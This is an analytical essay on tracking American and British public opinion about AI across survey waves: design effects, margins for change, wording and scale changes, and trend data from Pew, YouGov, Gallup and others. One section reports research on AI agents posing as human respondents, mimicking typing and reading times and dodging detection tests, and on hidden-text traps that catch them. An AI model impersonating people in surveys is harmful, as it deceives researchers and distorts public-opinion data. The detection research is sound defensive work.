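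The Ipsos sample isn't a perfect standard either. Its respondents also signed up to take surveys, so the conflicting results on a ban show that at least one of the samples is inaccurate, but not which one. The institute also weighted the Ipsos sample on more traits, including education and income. Still, the Ipsos sample was closer to census figures on education.

A larger pilot wouldn't solve this. With Prolific's design effect of 1.19, the margin of error would fall from about 11 points with 100 people to about one point with 10,000, but the estimate of support for a ban would still be around 57%.

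Suppose the institute had piloted the question on Prolific in November and then run its first wave with Ipsos in December. Support for a ban would have seemed to rise by nine points in a month, even if nobody had changed their mind. A useful pilot also tends to lead to new wording, so its percentages come from a question that is no longer used. Pilots on cheap samples can reveal faulty questions, but they can't supply the baseline for a trend. That has to come from a first wave with the final wording and the same recruitment method as the later waves.

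## How to measure change between waves

Pollsters can put the same questions to a new sample in each wave, which is called a repeated cross-section, or to the same respondents each time, which is called a panel study. The word "panel" causes confusion because polling companies also use it for their pools of regular respondents. Ipsos, for example, draws a separate sample from its KnowledgePanel for each Reuters/Ipsos poll, so those polls form a repeated cross-section.

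### New people or the same people

In September 2026, 39% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos series thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times. If the rise was real, 3% of Americans may have turned negative while nobody else changed their view, or 23% may have turned negative while 20% stopped being negative. A repeated cross-section can't distinguish these cases because it shows only the net change. A panel study can, because it records the same people's answers in both waves.

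Converse could discover non-attitudes only because he had a panel study. People who answer at random keep switching sides, but their switches cancel out, so a repeated cross-section would have made public opinion look steady. Similarly, the median forecast for AI timelines might stay the same for years while most people give a different number each time.

The main weakness of panel studies is that people drop out. Suppose 1,000 people take part in the first wave and 40% are negative about AI. If the negative people find the subject more interesting, 80% of them might return for the next wave, compared with 65% of the others. That leaves 320 negative people and 390 others, so the negative share rises to 45% even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the 710 returning people with their own earlier answers removes the false rise, but the result describes only people interested enough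 to return.

Taking part can also change people. Someone who has answered 20 questions about AI may start noticing news about it, try a chatbot or look up what "AGI" means. By the third wave, the panel may know more about AI than the public does. Pollsters can check for this by adding some new people to each wave. If newcomers and veterans with similar backgrounds answer differently, either the earlier interviews influenced the veterans or the people who stayed were unusual from the start.

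A repeated cross-section is usually the safer choice for tracking national opinion, partly because each new sample includes people who have recently turned 18 or moved to the country. Panel studies are better for finding out who changes their mind and why.

### What has to stay the same

Survey researchers have a rule that to measure change, you shouldn't change the measure. The rule applies to the question's wording, the answer scale, the question's position in the questionnaire, the source of the sample, the interview mode (such as online or telephone) and the weighting, because all of these can affect the percentages.

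Changing the answer scale between waves can create a large false trend. The Reuters/Ipsos question offers five answers, from "very positive" to "very negative", and in May 54% chose the middle answer, "mix of positive and negative" (Ipsos, 2026). In October, the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll drew on the same KnowledgePanel but apparently offered no middle answer. The Pulse of NH reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. If Reuters/Ipsos had switched to that question, the negative share would have seemed to jump by 18 points in three weeks. The wording also differed, but in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five American surveys and likewise notes that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

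News reports can also obscure the response scale. The Straits Times describes everyone who didn't call AI positive or negative in September as unsure or not answering. But in May and June the question had no "not sure" option and only 2% skipped it, so most of those people had presumably called the impact mixed. A pollster who relied on the news story to repeat the question would end up asking a different one.

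A question's position matters because earlier questions affect what people are thinking about when they answer it. In both May and June, Ipsos asked about AI's impact right after a question on respondents' own finances and well before a set of questions on data centers. About three-quarters expressed concern about the environment in the data center questions, so asking about AI's impact after them might well make the answers more negative. The September poll also asked about AI companies' efforts to prevent serious harm. If Ipsos asked that before the question on AI's impact, the 39% isn't strictly comparable with the 36%.

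Weighting matters more for questions on which groups differ more. Ipsos interviewed 411 Republicans in June and 324 in August, and weights by party to correct for such differences. In June, 29% of Republicans and 36% of independents were negative about AI. Without weighting, replacing the missing Republicans with independents would have raised the overall negative share by less than half a point. The same change would have moved approval of the president by about 3.5 points, because the two groups were 59 points apart on that question.

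### Is 39% more than 36%?

Each wave has its own sampling luck, so a change between two waves has a wider margin of error than either wave alone. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in separate samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Ipsos interviewed 1,215 people in August and 1,277 in September, so the margin for the rise in negative views is

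$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{1215}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{1277}}\approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. The rise was only 3 points, so these two waves alone don't establish that opinion changed. If it hadn't, luck would still produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

The 3-point margin that the Straits Times gives for the September poll is for a single percentage, not for a change, so it can't be used to judge whether a three-point rise is larger than sampling error. Weighting makes little difference here, since the design effect was 1.07 in May and 1.04 in June. Rounding matters more, because the unrounded figures could be as close as 36.4% and 38.5% or as far apart as 35.5% and 39.4%. The rise in the sample was therefore between two and four points.

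Ipsos has asked the question since March, and a longer series gives a better answer than two waves can.

| Wave in 2026 | Interviews | Negative | Rise by September | Margin for that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 15–18 | 1,271 | 35% | 4 points | 3.7 points |
| June 18–22 | 1,262 | 34% | 5 points | 3.7 points |
| August 21–24 | 1,215 | 36% | 3 points | 3.8 points |
| All three combined | 3,748 | 35% | 4 points | 3.1 points |

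A journalist could compare September with June and report a clear rise in negative views, or compare it with August and report no clear change. Combining the earlier waves avoids that choice and reduces the margin of error, because samples that happen to be too high or too low partly cancel out. The combined figures are decent evidence that Americans were more negative in September than over the previous few months.

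Still, the September figure attracted attention because it was the highest so far, and one wave in any series has to be the highest. If opinion never changed, the chance that a particular wave would differ this much from the others is about 1 in 80. But if Ipsos ran one wave a month from March to September, the chance that at least one of the seven would differ this much is a little under 1 in 10. If the figure stays near 39% in later waves, the rise was probably real. If it goes back to 35%, the September result reflected either sampling error or a brief reaction to that month's alarming news about AI.

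### How many interviews a small change takes

Before starting a series, a pollster should work out how likely it is to detect a change of a given size. Statisticians call this probability power, and they commonly aim for 80%. To detect a change of $d$ with 80% power, each wave needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 is the same as in the margin of error, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. For a rise from 36% to 39%, $n$ is about 4,100.

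With samples of the size Reuters/Ipsos used in August and September, the chance of detecting a true three-point rise is only about one in three, so the lack of a clear change between two waves is weak evidence that opinion is stable. If a true three-point rise were detected, the survey would overstate it, because only an observed rise of more than 3.8 points would exceed the margin of error.

Some surveys are large enough. Ipsos interviewed 4,531 people for a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) runs the UK government's tracker survey on data and AI, which is similarly large in every wave that CDEI compares. It included 4,320 online interviews in 2022 and 4,225 in 2023. Before weighting, the margin of error for a change between those two waves is at most 2.1 percentage points.

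Detecting a larger change takes far fewer people. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI will do "more to hurt" society rose from 44% to 52% in a year. That 8-point rise would exceed the margin of error with as few as 400 equally weighted people in each wave.

A panel study needs fewer people than a study that draws a new sample for each wave, because much of the sampling error is the same in both waves. If a panel has too many AI skeptics in August, it will have too many in September as well, and the excess cancels when one wave is subtracted from the other. If people's answers in the two waves correlate at $r$, the panel needs only about $1-r$ times as many people per wave. With a correlation of 0.6, about 1,600 people would be enough to detect a three-point rise, provided they all answered both waves.

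### Ten years from when?

When a question asks about a date relative to the survey, such as 10 years ahead, keeping the wording fixed changes the year it refers to. The Center for the Governance of AI reports 10-year forecasts for 2027 from the 2017 pilot and for 2028 from the 2018 survey. In a 2026 wave, the same wording would refer to 2036.

If respondents in a 2026 wave again gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance within 10 years, the public's forecast would have moved eight years later, even though the percentage was unchanged. Similarly, if the median respondent says "five years from now" in 2023, 2026 and 2029, the expected date moves from 2028 to 2031 and then to 2034.

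A respondent's predicted date can reasonably move later with each wave. If they believe an event has a 13% chance of happening each year, no matter how long people have already waited, then it always has about a 50% chance of happening within the next five years ($1-0.87^5\approx 0.50$), and they can give the same answer every year without contradiction. But after 10 years without the event, they should start to doubt the 13%, because it implied only a one-in-four chance of waiting that long.

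The public's 2018 forecast shows how hard it is to say what "no change" would mean. The average curve reached 50% in 2026, 54% in 2028 and 70% in 2038, so it would be at about 67% in 2036. If high-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived by 2026, the half of the probability that lay before that year no longer applies. Treating the average as one person's forecast, the chance of arrival in the following 10 years would then be

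$$\frac{0.67-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.34$$

If the public had learned nothing since 2018 except that the technology hadn't arrived, it should answer 34% in 2026. An answer of 54%, the same as before, would mean that people had become more confident that it was close. This assumes that respondents agree it hasn't arrived, which is no longer certain because the definition is dated.

Fixed dates avoid some of this confusion. If respondents in every wave give the probability by 2040, all the answers are about the same event. But the time left shrinks with each wave, so the probability should fall if nothing happens, and by 2039 the question would be nearly useless. A fixed date also doesn't show whether people feel the technology is getting closer.

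The choice matters less for general attitudes and when waves are close together. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years. It ran two waves about four months apart in 2026, so the 10-year period hardly moved between them.

For a long series of timeline questions, it is probably best to ask a random half of each sample about fixed years and the other half about rolling horizons. A new wave could ask the first half about 2028, 2038 and 2068, the years from the 2018 survey, and the other half about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Putting all six dates in one list would be cheaper, but it would change the answer format, and people may answer close to 50% for whichever date comes first.

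### Changing a question without losing the series

Sometimes a question has to change because its wording has dated or turns out to be faulty. The pollster can then use a split ballot in one wave, giving the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. The old version links that wave to the earlier ones, and the new version links it to the later ones. If the split takes place in wave 2, the change from wave 1 to wave 3 is

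$$(\text{old}_2-\text{old}_1)+(\text{new}_3-\text{new}_2)$$

Linking the two versions of the question through wave 2 widens the margin of error. With 1,000 people per wave and answers near 40%, the margin for a change from wave 1 to wave 3 would be 4.3 points if the question stayed the same. With the link it is 7.4 points, because wave 2 adds the sampling error of two groups of 500. Interviewing 4,000 people in wave 2 would reduce it to 5.3 points.

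The calculation also assumes that both versions would have shown the same change if the pollster had kept using them, which may not be true for AI. For example, if firms adopt AI faster in marketing than in production, the gap between the Census Bureau's old question about production and its new one about all business functions will grow, and a link from 2025 will no longer be accurate.

When pollsters change the sample source or interview mode, they should also run the old and new methods side by side for at least one wave. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of a switch, such as the one from Prolific to Ipsos, for a change of opinion.

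The UK tracker bases its wave-on-wave tables on online interviews alone. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* compares the third wave with the first two and also discusses people with very low digital familiarity, whom online surveys reach poorly. CDEI interviewed some people by telephone but publishes their data separately. Leaving the telephone data out of the tables prevents a change in that sample from being mistaken for a change in national opinion, but it also means the trend describes only people who take surveys online.

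Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its American Trends Panel was fully online from October 2016 to June 2024, with tablets and data plans for people who had no internet at home. The panel now includes some telephone interviews, for which Pew slightly modifies the questions.

Pew asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, and it randomly swaps the first two answers but always puts the third one last. People who hear a list tend to pick the last answer more often than people who read it, so the telephone interviews could raise the share who choose it, though probably only slightly. If 5% of people answered by telephone and hearing the list made them 10 points more likely to choose the last answer, the overall figure would rise by half a point, well within the survey's 1.8-point margin of error.

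### When the respondent is a program

A sample can also change without any decision by the pollster if AI programs start taking surveys in place of people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one such program, built with OpenAI's o4-mini model. It answered as an invented person with a given age, education, income and other traits, and used a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

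The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at questions designed to catch inattentive people. It also avoided detection by "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. It usually declined to attempt them, as a person would.

Westwood then considered deliberate manipulation. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, 10 to 52 false responses could have changed which candidate was ahead. Opinion on AI would be almost as easy to distort. In a poll of 1,277 people, adding about 60 programs that all answered "negative" would raise the negative share from 36% to 39%.

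Programs can distort a trend even if nobody intends it. If a share $f$ of the responses comes from programs, a share $b$ of the programs gives some answer and a share $p$ of real people gives it, the poll will report

$$(1-f)\,p+f\,b$$

If $f$, the share of programs in the sample, is constant, it biases every wave by about the same amount and has little effect on the trend, but a rising $f$ looks like a change of opinion. Suppose 39% of people but only 10% of programs answer that AI's impact is negative. If programs grow from 6% to 20% of the sample, the negative share will fall by about four points even though people's opinions haven't changed.

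Researchers dispute whether this is already happening. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood confuses people who use AI to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when given a link, and programs that join a survey platform and stay there undetected. He showed only that a program can complete a survey. A program that joined a platform would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and behavior. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between the three is fair.

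Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and hasn't let outside researchers check the tool.

The most useful evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. (This is Grace Zhang, not the Baobao Zhang of the 2018 survey.) They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no humans. These included checks for unusual typing patterns, and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. They then ran the survey on seven online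 platforms.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of the failures were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate among people surveyed in person. But the problem is clearly serious on Mechanical Turk, which the 2017 pilot on AI timelines used. A pollster who repeated that pilot there today could easily mistake answers from programs for a change in the public's forecasts.

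Suspected programs are especially worrying for surveys about AI because they seem to be more favorable to AI. On whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys, responses that failed the tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. The Mechanical Turk sample gave a much higher average rating than people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer significant after the team removed the flagged responses.

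Sophisticated programs might get past these tests. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Nobody could profit from it at that rate, but someone who wants to influence a poll might still use it, and the cost may well fall.

Probability panels are much safer, because people can't join them just by signing up. Westwood considers samples drawn from lists of addresses likely immune, and the Reuters/Ipsos series uses a probability panel. But a genuine panel member could still use an AI assistant to answer the questions, and people also cheat without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found groups of people sharing advice on how to get into surveys for the money. Many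 responses that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little English.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend varying the detection tests so that people who build survey-taking programs can't prepare for them. This makes sense for a single survey but conflicts with the rule against changing the measure. On Qualtrics, the typing test alone flagged 11.8% of respondents, and all five tests together flagged 19.6%. A pollster who went from one test to five between waves would remove another 7.8% of the sample, which alone could shift the result. As with a new question, the pollster can apply both the old and new screening rules for at least one wave and publish the results under each.

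## What the repeated surveys show

Most surveys about AI run only once. Our World in Data, which charts two YouGov series on automation and robot intelligence, notes that comparable opinion data over many years is rare. The series that go back far enough all show that Americans were more worried in 2023 than in 2021. Their results differ for the years since, and some of the most quotable trends are due as much to changes in the questions as to changes in opinion.

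### One jump, then a flat line

Pew runs the most consistent American series, asking people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six waves.

| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
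| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The waves are about as comparable as polls on AI get. All of them used the same probability panel, and the telephone interviews that Pew added after June 2024 can have moved the figures only slightly. The 2021 wave is the exception, because its question opened with a sentence describing AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. When Pew then dropped that sentence, the concerned share moved by one point, so either the sentence made little difference or a real change happened to cancel its effect. The 14-point jump came later, between two waves with the same wording.

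The flat trend in the concerned share since 2023 is misleading. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks that share down by age.

| Age | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | −2 |

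Pew emphasizes the rise among young adults. The figure for people aged 50 to 64 fell by almost as much, dropping steadily from 59% to 56%, 52% and 47% in successive waves. If each wave included 700 people in each age group, the margin of error for a change would be about 6 points, so neither change looks like chance.

Some of the fall comes from people moving between age groups. Since 2023, people from the next younger group have replaced three of the 15 birth years in the 50–64 group. The younger group was about 11 points less concerned, so this would lower the figure by roughly two points ($0.2\times 11\approx 2$). The other ten points or so come from people changing their minds or from differences between the samples.

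### Fear of extinction fell and came back

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46% were very or somewhat concerned in the first wave, in April 2023. That November, the figure was 43%. A year later it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov (2025) reports 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June. In the wave that ended on April 2, 2026, YouGov found 45%.

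So a comparison of the first wave with the latest shows no change, while a comparison that starts in late 2024 shows a rise of nine points. To judge that rise we need the design effect. YouGov's 2026 weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives

$$\text{deff}=1+0.809^2\approx 1.65$$

If the 2024 wave had a similar design effect, the margin of error for the difference is about 5.2 points, so both the rise and the earlier fall are probably real.

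The first wave had 20,810 adult respondents, and the latest had 1,099 adult citizens. In April 2023 the question was the last of three, and YouGov asked it days after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. In 2026 it came near the end of a long questionnaire, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether to trust AI with deadly force. Those earlier questions could have made people gloomier. But YouGov also ran a follow-up in April 2023 that asked about several possible causes of extinction, and nearly half of respondents were again concerned about AI, so the surrounding questions may not matter much here.

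The share of respondents who weren't sure rose from 13% to 18% between the first wave and the latest. Excluding them, the concerned share was about 53% in 2023 and 54% in 2026, which is still no change.

Anyone extending this series should check the wording of each poll. A separate YouGov survey found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI. It was slightly lower, though sampling error could explain the difference. Perhaps some people think of the danger from AI only when the question mentions AI.

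Other survey series give different results for the middle of this period. Gallup (2026) reports how many Americans think AI does more harm than good, based on surveys it runs with Bentley University.

| Year | YouGov: concerned about extinction | YouGov: negative effects on society | Gallup: more harm than good | Pew: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% (April), 43% (November) | – | 40% | 52% |
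| 2024 | 36% (December) | 34% (December) | – | 51% (August) |
| 2025 | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 31% | 50% (June) |
| 2026 | 45% (April) | 46% (April) | 39% | 52% (June) |

The Pew and YouGov results may not conflict. Pew's waves of August 2024 and June 2025 lie on either side of YouGov's low point, so an annual survey could have missed a short dip. Gallup's results are harder to reconcile with Pew's, because Gallup's figure fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's fell two. But Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects. A person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still judge that it does equal amounts of harm and good, which was the answer 52% gave Gallup in 2026. Feelings could have stayed the same while judgments of AI's effects improved and then worsened again. This is a guess, and checking it would take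 a single survey that asks both questions in several waves.

### Sentient AI in ten years, then in five

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey began in 2021 with 1,232 American adults. In its best-known trend, respondents' median estimate of the time until sentient AI arrives fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 years in spring 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 2023).

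The median expected wait halved in 18 months, but the change was not statistically significant. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. If 49% say five years or less and the next most popular answer is ten, the median is ten. If two more people in a hundred said five, the median would be five.

A change in the answer codes also makes the 2021 and 2023 medians harder to compare. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. In 2023 the institute swapped the two. It describes this as a minor change, but mistakes with the codes would raise the 2021 median and lower the 2023 one. In 2021 someone who believed sentient AI already existed might have typed 0, for zero years. The institute would then have counted that person as "never" and, if it treated the answers as it did in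 2023, left them out of the median. In 2023 someone who typed 0 to mean "never" was counted as expecting sentient AI immediately. The number of people who made these mistakes is unknown.

The evidence on perceived threat is better. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indexes between the two waves and found significant changes in nine, after adjusting for the number of tests. Americans felt more threatened by AI, attributed more of a mind to existing systems and reported more exposure to stories and news about AI. Most of their other attitudes changed little.

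Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI has risen across the waves, but publications differ on how much. The Sentience Institute reported 57.7% support for 2021, more than double the 24.4% that the median forecaster on Metaculus had predicted. The Sentience Institute (2023) announced 69% for 2023, but the report on the 2024 wave by Pauketat and colleagues gives 62% for 2023 and 66% for 2024, and doesn't mention the 69%.

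One candidate for the discrepancy is the treatment of people with no opinion. If 62% of all respondents supported a ban and 10% had no opinion, leaving those people out would give

$$\frac{62}{100-10}\approx 69\%$$

The 62% and 69% figures more likely come from different surveys than from different treatment of "no opinion" answers. Excluding those answers could raise 62% to 69%, but the 2024 report says its agreement figures already exclude them, so its 62% should be the higher version. The institute ran two surveys in 2023, the main wave and its supplement, and the announcement containing the 69% draws on more than one survey. Even between different surveys, seven points is more than sampling error would readily produce with samples of about 1,100 (the margin is 3.9 points), so the wording, the position of the question or the news must also have differed.

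Support rose steadily from 58% to 66% if the middle figure is 62%, but if it is 69%, support jumped by 11 points and then slipped back. The 62% figure is safer because one report gives all three figures in that series and compares them. The eight-point rise exceeds its margin of error of about four points but is smaller than the nine-point gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples of 2024. The institute recruits from several commercial panels, so a change in the mix could produce part of the trend.

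Support for a ban on sentient AI rose, but the share of people who believe sentient AI is possible was 35% in both 2021 and 2024. A change in that belief therefore does not explain the rise in support.

Pauketat (2026) says in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but gives no results from them.

### Two Wisconsin surveys, five and a half years apart

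The University of Wisconsin–Madison has published two reports titled *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The first (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey from February and March 2020, and the second (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes one from October 2025. The second report includes a comparison with "our 2022 topline report", meaning the first report, which the team updated in 2022. A chart that dated the first survey to 2022 would place it close to the release of ChatGPT, which came more than two and a half years after the survey.

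Respondents in both surveys rated how risky and how beneficial AI would be on the same five-point scale. The table combines the top two answers, "mostly" and "very".

| What people judged | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for "democratic society" (2020) or "society" (2025) | 32.8% | 48.6% |
| Risk for "most Americans" or "the average American" | 29.4% | 34.7% |
| Risk for "you personally" | 22.9% | 24.1% |
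| Benefit for "democratic society" or "society" | 18.7% | 25.5% |
| Benefit for "most Americans" or "the average American" | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| Benefit for "you personally" | 17.9% | 25.3% |

The 16-point rise in the first row is hard to interpret because the two surveys asked about different things. "Democratic society" suggests elections and free speech, while "society" could cover jobs, schools and everything else. The only risk item with the same target in both years, "you personally", rose by 1.2 points, which is within its margin of error of about 2.3 points before weighting.

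Meanwhile, the share expecting benefits for themselves rose by more than seven points, and that question also had the same target in both years. The rise could be real, since far more people had a use for AI in 2025. It could also come from the sample, because YouGov supplied the respondents in 2020 and Bovitz-Forthright did so in 2025. The definition of AI was also longer in 2025. The 2020 version said that AI can act without explicit human instructions. The 2025 version added that it can replace humans for many tasks, and gave examples ranging from music recommendations to the military and the police.

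The two surveys differ in too many ways to show a trend in perceived risk to society. But they give some reason to doubt that Americans simply became more negative about AI, because perceived benefits rose along with perceived risks.

### Careful management in Europe and America

Researchers can also compare answers to the same question across surveys by different organizations. For example, 88% of respondents in the 2017 Eurobarometer, a European Union poll, agreed that AI and robots require careful management, as did 82% in the 2018 American survey.

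The six-point gap is an effect of the "don't know" answers. According to GovAI, 7% of Europeans and 6% of Americans disagreed, which leaves about 5% and 12% who took no side. Among people who did take a side, the shares are

$$\frac{88}{88+7}\approx 93\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{82}{82+6}\approx 93\%$$

GovAI says that the "don't know" answers partly explain the low American ranking, but by this calculation they explain all of it. The difference may have more to do with how people were surveyed than with where they live. Eurobarometer interviewers visited people at home, while the Americans saw "don't know" listed as a choice on a screen.

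The Centre for the Governance of AI asked the question again in 2023, after chatbots had made AI familiar to far more people. Familiarity alone can raise agreement with a statement like this. If the American "don't know" share fell from 12% to 4% and everyone else split as before, agreement would rise from 82% to 89% without anyone changing sides. Since 93% of those with a view already agree, there is also almost no room for agreement to rise if people become more worried. The share who "totally agree" would be a better measure. It was about half in 2018, when Americans were asked about AI and robots together.

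In Britain, YouGov has asked a more informative question since 2016, in which people choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later, when no other cause had gained. Like the American version, the question only ranks the dangers, so a rise could in principle occur because people worry less about other dangers. But no change of wording is known to explain this rise, and ten points is too much for sampling error in a national poll of the usual size.

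### The 2018 questions still have no second wave

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 questions on high-level machine intelligence and the 13 governance challenges word for word with a new national sample. Machine learning researchers rated the challenges in 2019, but they were a different population and read reworded titles. The forecast of a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 and the importance ratings are therefore a baseline with no true second wave to compare them with.

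In the spring 2026 wave, YouGov asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Forty-four percent called it very or somewhat likely, and another 10% chose "it already is", an answer the 2018 survey didn't offer. These results can't be compared with the 2018 survey's 54% because YouGov's question gave no date and no definition.

The same YouGov survey asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, both now and a decade from now. For translation, 47% thought AI was already better than professionals and 45% thought it would be in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. Taken at face value, Americans expect almost no progress in these skills over the decade, but people who answered the questions about now and the future one after the other may just have repeated themselves. The results are also hard to compare with those from 2018,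 when Americans thought machines would probably beat the typical person at nearly everything within a decade. The newer question compares AI with professionals and doesn't ask for probabilities, so the difference may not mean that the public has become far more skeptical.

### ChatGPT, personal use and the warnings of September 2026

The usual explanation for the jump in concern is the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. When Pew interviewed people from December 12 to 18, about two weeks later, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, one point more than in 2021. The jump came in the following seven and a half months.

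That timing rules out an immediate effect of the release, but not a delayed one, since most people first heard of ChatGPT or tried it in 2023. It also doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in those months, including the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In the British figures, AI also rose sharply up the list of extinction causes at some point between February 2022 and the middle of 2023, so a purely American event is unlikely to be the main cause.

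News coverage, which reached everyone, fits the growth in concern across age groups better than chatbot use does. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, concern grew by 13 points among people under 30 and by 16 points among those aged 50 to 64. If chatbot use had caused the alarm, concern should have grown most among young adults, who took up chatbots faster than people in their fifties. The AIMS results also support the news explanation, because exposure to stories about AI and the sense of threat rose together, though two waves can't show which led to which.

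Since then, personal use has become the more common explanation, usually in the hopeful form that people will relax once they know the technology. YouGov's June 2025 wave seems to support this. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 27% expected negative effects on society, compared with 47% of everyone. Weekly users were 32% of the sample, so the figure for the rest must have been

$$\frac{47-0.32\times 27}{0.68}\approx 56\%$$

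But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so the 29-point gap overstates how much use changes opinion. Even if use caused the whole gap, the rise in weekly use from 32% to 37% by spring 2026 would have lowered the negative share by only about 1.5 points, and it fell by one point. In the half year before June 2025, the negative share rose by 13 points. Growing use can't explain that rise, since it would be expected to lower the negative share.

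Knowing about AI does not reliably calm people. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, yet concern has grown most in that group.

Among young people, jobs are a more promising explanation. According to Pew, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose only from 69% to 72%. Other polls also show a rise nationwide. In Quinnipiac University's surveys (2026), the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

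Workers' worry about their own jobs, however, has barely changed. YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026, with the three waves reported in between all at 34% to 36%. In the latest wave, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work to AI. Expectations for the country have worsened, but people's views of their own position have changed little. The Wisconsin figures for personal risk also stayed flat. This suggests that people are reacting mostly to what they hear about AI and less to what it has done to them. Their expectations could still be right, since news can be a better guide to the country's future than one person's workplace.

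The third explanation is the public warnings by AI company staff in September 2026. Most of the series can't yet be used to test it because they have no wave after the warnings. YouGov's latest wave ended on April 2, Pew's on June 28, and the third wave of the National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), on August 1. Only the Reuters/Ipsos series has waves before and after the warnings, and its rise in negative views between August and September is within the margin of error.

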